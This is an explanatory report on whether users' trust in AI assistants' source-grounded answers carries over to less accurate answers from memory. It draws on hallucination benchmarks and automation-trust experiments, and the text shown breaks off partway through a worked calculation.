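# Does trust in AI answers drawn from supplied sources carry over to answers given from memory?

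## Grounded answers, ungrounded answers and over-trust

People use assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to work on documents and also to answer questions with no document at hand. A lawyer might paste a contract into an assistant and ask for a summary of its termination clauses. This task is grounded, because the answer should come from a text that the user supplied or a search retrieved. The lawyer might then ask which courts have enforced such clauses. If the model has no source to draw on, the task is ungrounded, and the model has to answer from what it learned in training or by its own reasoning.

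Models are usually more accurate when they answer from supplied sources than from memory, but both kinds of answer appear in the same window and in the same fluent prose. A lawyer who has checked twenty of an assistant's summaries and found them all correct may start to accept the case law it gives from memory too. This would be a spillover, a change in trust on one task that comes from experience with another, and it would extend trust to work where the assistant deserves less of it. Any such spillover matters only if the two kinds of answer are hard to tell apart and differ in accuracy.

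### How a model produces each kind of answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers fixed by training, and on its context, which is the text currently available to the model, including the user's question, any documents, and the conversation so far.

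When a person asks a question without supplying any sources, the facts in the answer have to come from the model's parameters. These hold statistical traces of the training text rather than a library the model can consult. The traces are strong for facts that appeared often and weak for facts that appeared rarely. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and struggled more when it was real but obscure. The researchers suspect that an obscure item leaves just enough trace for a guess to succeed occasionally.

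When a model is given a source text, it can copy or paraphrase the relevant words from its context. It still needs its parameters to read and write, and nothing in the procedure keeps remembered facts separate from the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of accuracy tests from Google, includes in every document task an instruction to use only the document. Without such an instruction, an answer may properly combine the document with remembered facts.

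In retrieval, software searches a database or the web and adds the results to the context, and the model then proceeds as it would with a pasted document. In Cheng and colleagues' search test, the model started each search by writing a request. The software sent it to a search engine and added the results to the context, and the model then searched again or answered. The models averaged between three and five searches per question.

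A single conversation can therefore shift from grounded to ungrounded answers without the user doing anything unusual. The model may search for one question and not for the next. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) warned in *AA-Omniscience* that models may call tools unnecessarily and ignore them when they need them. A contract may stay in the context while the user's questions go beyond what it covers, or a search may return pages that lack the fact, which the model then supplies from memory. Earlier answers also stay in the context, so an invented reference in one turn becomes part of the text the model works from in the next. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn of a conversation came back later. An ungrounded answer can be worded just like a grounded one, although some assistants show source links or a notice that a search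 took place.

### How large the accuracy gap is

The cleanest comparison is to ask the same model the same questions with and without sources, as Fan and colleagues did for two models in February 2026. They posed difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, had a second model ask two follow-up questions each time, and required citations for factual claims. An automated judge looked up the cited sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist as described or did not support it. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge counted any response that relied on a nonexistent software package or function. The table gives the hallucination rates in per cent.

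| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. Most of the reduction came in research and medicine. The rate rose by two or three points for GPT in law and for Claude in programming.

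The 60% figure counts true claims with wrong citations as hallucinations, so it is not the share of claims that were false. The model without search also had to produce its citations from memory, which is hard. The questions were difficult by design, and newer models have since replaced both of the models tested. Still, the direction of the result is not in much doubt. In 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card listed better factual scores for the company's o3 model with browsing than the company had first published for it.

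More recent figures for answers from memory alone come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the model-benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It covers expert-level facts in fields such as law, health and software, and models answer without documents or tools. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. A year earlier, Jackson and colleagues had reported a best accuracy of 39% on the first version of the test, shared by GPT-5 and Grok 4. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the gap between those two scores.

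When a model cannot answer a question correctly, it can give a wrong answer or abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks the information. Accuracy does not distinguish between the two. The test's net score does, because it is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so with 68% right it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and Artificial Analysis put its hallucination rate at 11%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right. These figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions, was wrong on about 5%, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1, the model with the most knowledge, thus gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon.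 This matters to users because they often cannot tell when an answer is wrong, but they can see when a model abstains. Anthropic described the same trade-off between two versions of one model. On factual questions without sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues published models' scores on supplied documents and from memory, but the two sets of questions were different, so the scores cannot establish how much a document helps any of these models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on supplied documents, 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, 55.8% and 77.7%. Gemini 3 Pro did worse on documents (69.0%) than from memory (76.4%). The memory questions ask for a single fact each, and the researchers kept only those that five open models had all failed. The document tasks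 call for long answers, which leave more room for error. The scores do show that a grounded task can be hard enough to produce more failures than an ungrounded one.

Some questions are easy to answer without sources. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, an older test built around well-documented topics, models of the GPT-5 family hallucinated on only about 1% of claims without web access. A user who asks about famous people and standard textbook material will find an assistant's answers from memory excellent. Those answers become less reliable as the questions become more obscure, and the user may find it as hard to tell when this happens as to tell whether an answer came from search or memory.

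### Errors within grounded answers

Giving an AI assistant source documents does not keep unsupported claims out of its answers. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three assistants on a reporting task. They collected 300 documents, nearly all news articles and legal papers, on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from a user's own documents and attaches citations, five questions ranging from very broad to very specific. Each tool worked with samples of 10 and 100 documents. Gemini and NotebookLM also worked with all 300, but ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One of the researchers read the 40 responses sentence by sentence and marked what the documents did not support.

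Hagar and colleagues found at least one hallucination in 13% of NotebookLM's responses, 40% of ChatGPT's and 40% of Gemini's. These percentages are rough because each tool gave only 10 or 15 responses (NotebookLM's 13% is two responses), and the researchers call their findings directional. They tested the products in July and August 2025, and OpenAI and Google, which make them, have since released newer models. The test also can't show why NotebookLM did better, because the tools used different underlying models and handled the documents differently. ChatGPT and NotebookLM retrieved passages, while Gemini took in the whole collection at once.

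The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. The tools seldom invented names or numbers, but they described documents in ways the text did not justify, such as stating that an article was for a general audience. They also dropped attributions, for example by presenting as fact a senator's opinion, given at a hearing, about the dangers of TikTok. A reader who checks the names and dates will usually find them correct, and may then trust the tool too much, even for work with supplied documents.

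Web search also leaves some errors in place. In the research-paper questions of Fan and colleagues, search cut the share of claims with a missing or wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for the Claude model, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for the GPT model. Search therefore removed most of the fabricated citations, which point to nothing, but left many unsupported citations, which point to a real source that does not say what the model cites it for. One cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results, so they could cite a paper without having its full text in the context.

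A single answer therefore often contains both grounded and ungrounded claims, with one sentence restating the document and the next adding something from elsewhere.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

In research on automation, trust is a person's expectation that a system will perform well at a task. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting an answer without checking it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe overreliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not, and they stress that it is a behaviour, not a feeling. A questionnaire about trust is weak evidence about reliance, because someone with a deadline may rely on an assistant they do not much trust, and a cautious person may check an answer they fully expect to be right.

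Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability. Over-trust is poor calibration in which the person expects the system to be more accurate on a given task than it is. John Lee and Katrina See discussed these ideas in an influential 2004 review of research on trust in automation. They also introduced specificity, the degree to which a person ties trust to a particular part or function of a system. A driver with high specificity might trust a car's cruise control but not its lane-keeping, while a driver with low specificity would trust or distrust the car as a whole.

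With high specificity, a user trusts an AI assistant's summaries of a supplied contract to a different degree than the case law it gives from memory. When a system has several automated parts, researchers call trust component-specific if people judge each part by its own record, and system-wide if they treat all the parts as one unit. Drivers can tell a car's parts apart fairly easily because its functions have names and separate switches, whereas a chat assistant has one text box for everything. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such general-purpose systems can foster "an illusion of universal competence", and that users may take polished prose as a sign of reliable content. Their argument draws on existing research, but it does not settle how much trust users carry from one task to another.

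If people cannot see whether an answer rests on a source, a single level of trust may be the best they can do, so low specificity is not always the user's mistake. That level of trust is wrong when their experience comes mostly from one kind of task and their question belongs to the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a user has no idea how accurate an assistant is, and considers every accuracy rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The user checks 20 summaries of supplied documents and finds all 20 correct. The standard rule for updating such a belief gives the expected accuracy of the next answer:

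(20 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 21/22, or about 95%.

Suppose a check takes 10 units of time or money and always catches an error, while an undetected error loses the user 100 units. Skipping the check then has an expected loss of 100 × 1/22, or about 4.5, which is less than 10, so the user is right to stop checking summaries. Under these assumptions, skipping is better whenever expected accuracy is above 90%, which it first is after nine correct summaries in a row.

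The user then asks recall questions, which the assistant answers from memory with 60% accuracy. The true expected loss from skipping a check is now 40 units, four times the 10 units a check takes. But a user who carries over the 95% figure from the summaries still estimates the loss at 4.5 units and skips the check. Skipping checks saved 5.5 units per summary by the user's own estimate, but it now adds an expected loss of 30 units per question compared with checking.

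The carry-over does not have to be complete for this to happen. If the user counts each correct summary as a fraction *w* of a correct recalled answer, their expected accuracy on recall questions is (20*w* + 1) / (20*w* + 2). Trust is entirely component-specific when *w* is 0, where the user expects 50% accuracy and checks, and system-wide when *w* is 1. The user stops checking as soon as *w* exceeds 0.4, so someone who gives a correct summary less than half the weight of a correct recalled answer can still end up accepting recalled answers unchecked.

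Experience could correct the error. If a user with system-wide trust saw five recall answers and knew that two were wrong, their estimate would drop to 24/27, or 89%, and checking would again seem worthwhile. But the user has stopped checking, which is the main way they would learn that an answer is wrong.

The example assumes that the assistant always answers, and abstention changes the calculation. In figures from Artificial Analysis, excluding partial answers, Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 24% of the questions it answered and Gemini 4 Carbon on about 7%. With the example's values, skipping the check would lose 24 units per answer with Claude Fable 5.1 and 7 with Gemini 4 Carbon. Never checking answers to those questions would be over-reliance with Claude Fable 5.1 but reasonable with Gemini 4 Carbon. The harm from a spillover therefore depends on the model as well as the user.

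### What a direct test requires

A direct test of spillover has to vary people's experience on grounded tasks and then measure their reliance on ungrounded ones. Researchers could randomly assign participants to see an assistant either get nearly all of a series of document tasks right or fail on a substantial share of them. Everyone would then ask the same assistant the same ungrounded questions, in the same window, and receive the same answers, whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance. Participants could check any answer, but checking would take time or money. If those who had seen the better document work accepted more of the wrong answers unchecked, trust would have spilled over into reliance on ungrounded answers.

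Some further design choices would make such a result easier to interpret. Participants should get no feedback on the ungrounded questions until the end, because it would teach them directly how accurate the assistant is on those questions. They should also state how accurate they expect the assistant to be on each kind of task, so that the researchers can tell over-trust from haste. A third group could see a label on every answer that has no source behind it. If the label removed the effect, people had probably failed to notice the change of task without it; if the effect persisted, they had noticed and trusted the assistant anyway. A fourth group could get the ungrounded answers from an assistant with a different name, which would separate trust in one product from a better opinion of AI in general.

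The researchers would also need to compare participants' expectations with the assistant's actual accuracy, because spillover can be harmless. If good experience with answers drawn from documents leads someone to expect 60% of recall answers to be correct instead of 40%, and 60% are correct, that person's calibration has improved.

None of the studies above has this design. The benchmarks and the newsroom test establish that the accuracy gap exists on many kinds of question, but they scored only what models wrote and had no users whose reliance could be measured.

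## Experiments with several automated aids of unequal reliability

Psychologists who study automation in factories and aircraft have asked a similar question, whether experience with one automated part of a machine changes how people treat the others. The first results suggested that it does not. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which could run automatically or by hand. One subsystem sometimes failed to act, while the other two worked perfectly. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews this work and reports that trust was component-specific, meaning that people's trust in one subsystem could change while their trust in the others stayed the same. Later experiments with flight instruments produced the opposite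 result.

### The gauge experiments

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gave 36 participants a simulated mission with an unmanned aircraft. Participants watched two gauges for system failures, and each gauge had its own automated aid to help diagnose them, with the two aids differing in reliability. Participants also had to use a control to follow a moving target (a pursuit tracking task), so they could not give the gauges their full attention. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), describing the experiment in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, list the reliability levels as 100%, 85% and 75%, and add that participants could follow or ignore an aid.

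Participants' trust was system-wide. They combined their experience with both aids into a single estimate of reliability, so an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one. Rice and colleagues point out as weaknesses that the sample was small and came from one university, and that with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half of the system. The tracking task may be another weakness, because people who are busy with something else may have no attention to spare for judging each aid separately.

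Follow-up experiments addressed some of these objections. In 2010, Rice and Geels used four gauges, with three perfect aids for every imperfect one, and dropped the tracking task. Participants still trusted the aids as a group rather than individually. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable, and tested the effects of giving participants information and feedback about the aids. Both improved overall performance, but agreement rates, which show how often participants went along with an aid, still followed a largely system-wide pattern. Lopez and colleagues describe a similar outcome in a 2016 experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw. Feedback on every component stopped people from trusting all of them equally, but one unreliable component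 still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

The largest version, in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), had eight gauges. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. For some participants the poor aid gave false alarms, reporting failures that had not happened, and for others it missed real failures. Both kinds of error reduced people's dependence on the seven perfect aids, and false alarms reduced it more.

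Distrust can spread even when people have only read about a failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people in the United States to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks drop by mistake, or the same flight without the fault. Those who read about the fault gave lower trust ratings to the masks and to other devices on the plane. A second survey of 120 people, about a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light, had the same result. In both surveys, people who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail lost more trust in the devices that had not failed, so the researchers suggest that the effect may be partly emotional. It could also be sensible, since a passenger who sees one system fail has some reason to wonder how well the airline maintains the rest. The surveys measured stated trust in an imagined situation, so they provide little evidence about reliance.

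Not everyone pools trust in this way. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues had 13 experienced fighter pilots supervise four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. An experiment with 13 people could easily have missed a modest effect, and Lyons called for replication. Experience may still matter. Lopez and colleagues note that only three studies of multi-part systems ran over several days, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. Most of the others tested students for about an hour on a system they had never used.

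### Whether a good aid raises trust in a poor one

These experiments mostly concern distrust spreading from a poor aid to good ones. If that happened with an AI assistant, a user who caught it inventing a citation would also start to doubt its summaries and waste time checking good ones. The over-trust this report examines would come from the opposite effect, in which good summaries raise trust in unreliable answers from memory.

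If people pool their experience, both effects should occur. Suppose a participant in the eight-gauge experiment gave equal weight to every aid. The pooled estimate would be:

(7 × 100% + 1 × 70%) / 8 = 96.25%

That estimate is less than 4 points too low for each perfect aid but more than 26 points too high for the poor one. As the number of good aids grows, people underestimate them less and overestimate the poor one more. A person who uses an assistant mainly for summaries and only occasionally for recall is in much the same position. But people may not weigh evidence so evenly. If they count one failure as much as several successes, a poor aid will lower the estimate more than this calculation implies, and the good aids will raise it less.

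Ross (2008) tested both directions in the last of four experiments in the doctoral dissertation *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*. About 300 people each watched two video feeds of a search through an office building and had to say whether each clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or nothing. Each feed had its own adviser, whose recommendations the participant could accept or reject. Some participants had two poor advisers (75% reliable), some had two good ones (95% reliable), and some had one of each. Ross did not tell participants how reliable the advisers were. In an earlier experiment, people had scored about 82% on this kind of task without help, so the good advisers were more accurate than people working alone and the poor ones were less accurate.

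Stated trust in a poor adviser averaged 6.03 on a nine-point scale when its partner was good, compared with 5.59 when its partner was also poor. The evidence for this effect is weak. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) only because Ross used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.09.

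Participants agreed with the poor adviser about 77% of the time, whether its partner was good or poor. A poor partner reduced agreement with a good adviser from 85% to 83%, which was just significant. Stated trust in the good adviser fell from 7.07 to 6.84, which was not significant. All of these effects are small. Participants with one adviser of each kind clearly told them apart, since they trusted the good one more and agreed with it more often.

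The increase in trust also depended on what participants thought the advisers were. All the recommendations came from software, but Ross told some participants that they came from two students, and others that they came from two robots of the same model or of different models. When participants thought the advisers were students, pairing the poor adviser with a good one raised trust in the poor one from 5.40 to 6.30. When they thought the advisers were robots of the same model, trust barely changed. Ross had expected robots of the same model to affect each other most, so the result does not support the idea that trust passes more easily between things that look alike.

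Ross measured reliance as agreement with an adviser, but participants could see the video clips for themselves. Someone who ignored the adviser completely would still have agreed with it much of the time, because both would often have been right. This makes it hard to detect how much trust added to reliance. A person who asks an AI assistant which courts have enforced a clause may have no opinion of their own to compare with the answer, in which case trust has more influence on what they do.

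### One voice or four

In most of these experiments, each automated part had its own display, whereas an AI assistant answers every question in the same voice. Lopez and colleagues tested whether the number of voices matters. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either with a slider or by leaving it to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice.

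In the first 12 trials, the automation worked perfectly in every room. In the next 48, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time, while the automation in the other rooms stayed perfect. After each block, the students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded how often students used the automation. The figures below are averages, and those for the other rooms combine the bedroom, kitchen and dining room.

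| | One voice, before failures | One voice, after failures | Four voices, before failures | Four voices, after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use in living room (% of trials) | 35 | 28 | 35 | 22 |
| Use in other rooms (% of trials) | 34 | 51 | 36 | 35 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room, so trust was component-specific. With one voice, trust in the living room also fell, but trust in the other three rooms unexpectedly rose by almost 20 points. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, a failing part lowered trust in neighbouring parts.

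Lopez and colleagues read the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because students' opinions of three rooms changed although the rooms' reliability did not. They also mention another reading, in which the failures may have given students something to compare the working rooms with. Those three rooms were perfect throughout, so the rise in trust from 46 to 65 brought it closer to the level their reliability warranted. On that reading, students with one voice calibrated their trust better, and separate voices did not help.

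Neither reading suggests that the reliable rooms protected trust in the unreliable one. Trust in the living room fell by more than half even when it shared a voice with three rooms that never failed, about as much as when it had its own voice. But the assistant announced each failure aloud, so no user could overlook one.

The number of voices made no statistically significant difference to how much students used the automation. Across both groups, students used it less in the living room after it began to fail there, and more in the other rooms. Average use in those other rooms rose by about 17 percentage points with one voice and hardly changed with four. With 41 students in each group and large differences between individuals, the experiment may have been too small to confirm a real difference. It does not establish that giving each function its own voice would change what people rely on.

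### Complacency on a single task

People can also become careless with one automated aid after it has worked well for a long time, which researchers call automation complacency. Ross cites Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who in 1993 defined it as being slow or inaccurate in detecting a failure of the automation. In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed complacency mainly to how people divide their attention. When a person has several tasks and one seems to be running well on its own, they check it less often and so miss the occasional failure. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

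People can, however, come to depend more on an aid without becoming complacent. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 people use an imperfect aid to detect threats while doing a tracking task. As participants gained experience, they depended on the aid more and their scores improved. Dependence becomes complacency only when people pay the aid so little attention that they miss errors they should have caught.

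Complacency and spillover differ in which task the good record comes from. A lawyer who has found twenty summaries correct, then skims the next one and misses an error, has become complacent because of a good record on the same kind of task. With spillover, the record comes from a different task, and the assistant may have no good record on the current one.

A lawyer who is used to accepting an assistant's answers may accept a citation given from memory without noticing that the task has changed, much as a pilot may lose track of which mode an autopilot is in. The lawyer is then acting out of habit, not from any belief about how accurate the assistant's memory is. This looks the same as trust carrying over, but the remedies differ. A lawyer who wrongly expects citations from memory to be accurate needs to learn the error rate, while one who is not paying attention may already know it and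 needs something to interrupt the habit.

In the gauge experiments, too, participants who were busy with the tracking task might have treated a good aid and a poor aid alike because they had stopped watching both. That explanation is less likely because people also pooled their trust in the experiments without a tracking task.

### How far the comparison with AI assistants holds

In one respect, the gauge experiments probably understate the problem. Each aid had its own gauge, so participants could see which aid had made a mistake, and many still pooled their trust. Even strong visual differences may not prevent this. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which participants who worked with four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape pooled their trust just as those with four similar drones did. An AI assistant usually gives its users far less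 help in telling its functions apart.

The spread of distrust also seems to depend on which parts people see as belonging to the same system. In *System-Wide Trust* (2022), people's ratings of how similar the parts of a system were, and how closely related in function, helped predict how far distrust would spread from a failed part. A summary of supplied sources and an answer from memory come from the same product and are written in the same prose, which should make people more likely to trust or distrust them together.

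An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In 1996, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component. Summarising and recalling are arguably two functions of one component. However, the finding is not secure. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one attempt, from 2021, whose data did not match the original pattern.

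The biggest difference between these experiments and everyday use of an AI assistant is how easily people can see mistakes. Ross found that the more obvious an adviser's error was, the less often participants agreed with its next correct recommendation. They agreed 80% of the time after a false alarm and 95% of the time after a miss. False alarms are easier to notice because a person can look for the reported bomb and not find it, whereas someone who has also overlooked a bomb won't know that the adviser missed it.

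Many users will not notice a fabricated citation, because it looks real until somebody searches for the case. The living room in the smart-home experiment quickly earned a bad reputation because the assistant announced its failures. An assistant that invents citations may never earn one, and its user would see a good record on summaries and none on recall. The experiments offer only weak evidence that good aids raise trust in poor ones, but the people in them could see at least some of the poor aid's errors, so the results give little reassurance about errors that stay hidden.

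It is also harder to call pooling a mistake when the system is an AI assistant. The aids in the gauge experiments worked independently, so one aid's record did not help predict another's. An AI assistant uses the same language model to summarize sources and to answer from memory, and a model that is good at one may well be better than average at the other. Some carry-over of trust could then be reasonable, provided the user still expects answers from memory to be less accurate.

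The gauge aids also all did the same job, so participants could learn that two of them differed in accuracy only by keeping track of each one's errors. Someone who uses an assistant for summaries and then for recall can also consider how the tasks differ. People may already believe that one task is harder for a machine than the other, and an experiment with one assistant on several tasks can test whether that belief limits how much trust they carry over.

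## An experiment on one assistant used for three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people form a new estimate of an assistant's accuracy for each task or carry one over from the previous task. They had 240 people in the United States use one simulated assistant for three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. Unlike the gauge experiments, where several aids with separate displays all did the same job, this experiment had a single assistant do different jobs, as ChatGPT or Claude does.

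### How the experiment worked

The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on pictures. Every participant did ten trials of each task, for 7,200 trials in all. The task order varied so that each came first, second and third equally often.

Before starting a task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next answer right. On each trial they chose either to answer themselves or to let the assistant answer for them, which measured how much they relied on it. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and rated the assistant again. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

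The accuracy levels follow the rough order of difficulty in published benchmarks, but they do not describe any real product. The grammar level is especially odd because a sentence is either correct or incorrect, so an assistant that is right 30% of the time does worse than a coin toss. Participants did not expect this. Among people who had finished the previous task with the same belief, starting estimates for the three tasks differed by less than three points on average.

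### How much belief carried over

Biswas and colleagues fitted a regression to the 480 starting beliefs from participants' second and third tasks:

starting belief = constant + β × (final belief in the previous task) + task + position + person + error

The task and position terms account for differences between the three tasks and between tasks done second and third. The person term accounts for people who give higher or lower numbers throughout. A β of 0 would mean that people carry over none of their belief in the assistant from one task to the next, and a β of 1 would mean that they carry over all of it. The estimate was 0.296, so someone who finished one task with 10 points more belief in the assistant started the next about 3 points higher. A simpler regression that pools all the observations and omits the person term gave 0.432, or about 4 points. The table also includes two estimates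 from the paper's appendix.

| Predictor of starting belief | Method | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final belief in previous task | Mixed model (with person term) | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| Final belief in previous task | Pooled regression | 0.432 | 0.045 |
| Final belief in previous task | Each person compared only with themselves | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| Assistant's actual accuracy in previous task | Mixed model (with person term) | 0.088 | 0.023 |

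The way people use a rating slider may inflate the two larger slopes. Someone who favors the upper end of the scale, or who thinks well of machines in general, will finish one task and start the next with high ratings even if no trust carries over. Each extra point on a five-point questionnaire about trust in automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. The mixed model only partly corrects for this, because it assumes that the person term is unrelated to people's final beliefs in the previous task, and a slider habit affects both.

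Comparing each participant only with themselves removes the effect of any stable habit. The slope then falls to 0.041, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But this estimate is probably too low. The method relates the change in a person's final belief between the first and second tasks to the change in their starting belief between the second and third. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will probably also finish it high, because beliefs move slowly. That raises the change in final belief and lowers the change in starting belief, which lowers the slope. The true carryover per point of belief probably lies between 0.04 and 0.3.

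A cleaner test uses the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task instead of people's ratings of it. The researchers set that accuracy, so people's habits in using the slider can't influence it. The slope was 0.088, which means that starting belief differed by about 5 points (0.088 × 60) between a previous task at 30% accuracy and one at 90%. This effect is statistically clear but small. It is smaller than the slope for belief partly because accuracy can carry over only by first changing what a person believes. If each extra point of accuracy raised the final belief by half a point, for example, a slope of 0.088 would imply a carryover of about 0.18 per point of belief.

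Even this test is flawed because the researchers tied accuracy to the type of task. The assistant was always 90% accurate on picture questions and never 90% accurate on the other tasks. People who had just finished the picture questions might have expected more of it because answering questions about pictures looks impressive, however accurate the answers are. Biswas and colleagues justify the fixed pairing by saying they needed to follow each person through several levels of accuracy. They could have done that and still varied the pairing, by making the assistant 90% accurate at grammar for some participants and at travel planning for others.

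The slope may also understate the influence of earlier experience. Half of the 480 observations come from participants' third task. By then, everyone had completed both of the others, so participants differed only in which one they had done more recently.

The slope also does not separate trust from distrust. The regression fits one line to moves from good tasks to bad and from bad to good, so the slope would be positive even if most of the carryover were distrust.

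### Whether starting afresh would be rational

Biswas and colleagues treat a slope of zero as the rational benchmark, reasoning that the tasks were unrelated. Within the experiment, the previous task was indeed uninformative, because the assistant was scripted to get 30% of the grammar items right whatever had come before. But participants did not know this and had to rely on what they knew about assistants in general.

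If assistants that are good at one task tend to be good at another, a good record on the first is evidence about the second. Suppose a user thinks of all the assistants they might have been given, and of how accuracy on tasks A and B varies among them. Under the usual linear model, the best estimate for B is:

expected accuracy on B = average on B + *r* × (spread on B / spread on A) × (believed accuracy on A − average on A)

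Here *r* is the correlation between the two accuracies across assistants, and the spreads are standard deviations. If the spreads are equal, the correct slope is *r*, so a slope of 0.3 is right when the correlation is 0.3. Starting afresh is right only when the correlation is zero, which would be surprising because one language model usually does all of an assistant's tasks.

Suppose assistants average 70% accuracy on A and 60% on B, with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.3. A user who has concluded that their assistant is 90% accurate on A should expect 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 66% on B. Ignoring the result on A would give an estimate of 60%, which is too low, while assuming the same accuracy on B would give 90%, which is far too high.

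Researchers cannot identify over-trust from the slope alone, because users' expectations also depend on how accurate they think assistants are on average. A user who wrongly thinks that assistants average 80% on B will expect 86%, even if their slope of 0.3 is correct. That estimate is 20 points too high, but none of the error comes from spillover. To separate this kind of error from spillover, researchers would have to know how accurate people think assistants are on each task before they have seen any work.

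We also can't assume that scores vary between assistants as much on supplied documents as on recall. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the scores of three leading models varied far more on recall, but three models are too few to establish a general pattern. If recall does vary more between assistants, the correct slope for predicting recall scores from document scores would be steeper than the correlation, and a fair amount of carryover could be justified. The user would still need to start from a realistic average for recall.

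So the experiment is good evidence that people do not judge the assistant afresh on each task, but much weaker evidence that they are irrational. To tell whether they are, we would need to know how strongly a real assistant's accuracy is correlated across grammar, travel planning and picture questions, which we cannot learn from scripted answers.

### How slowly experience corrects a belief

A wrong starting belief does less harm if people correct it quickly. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues compared participants' changes of belief with those of an ideal Bayesian, who revises a belief by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. How far a Bayesian moves depends on how firmly they first held the belief. The researchers inferred this firmness by asking participants what they would think of the assistant if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

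Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the Bayesian would have (standard error 0.06). This estimate uses only 3,430 changes of belief, because many participants' answers to the hypothetical questions failed the strictest quality checks. Looser checks admitted up to 6,560 changes and gave estimates between 0.47 and 0.49. Careless answers to those questions would alone push the estimate below 1, so participants may have learned somewhat faster than it implies.

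To see what half-speed learning does, take a user who starts a task expecting 85% accuracy when the truth is 60%. Assume that they hold this belief with a prior weight of 10, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, 8.5 of them correct. They now see ten typical outcomes, six right and four wrong. A Bayesian would expect:

(8.5 + 6) / (10 + 10) = 72.5%

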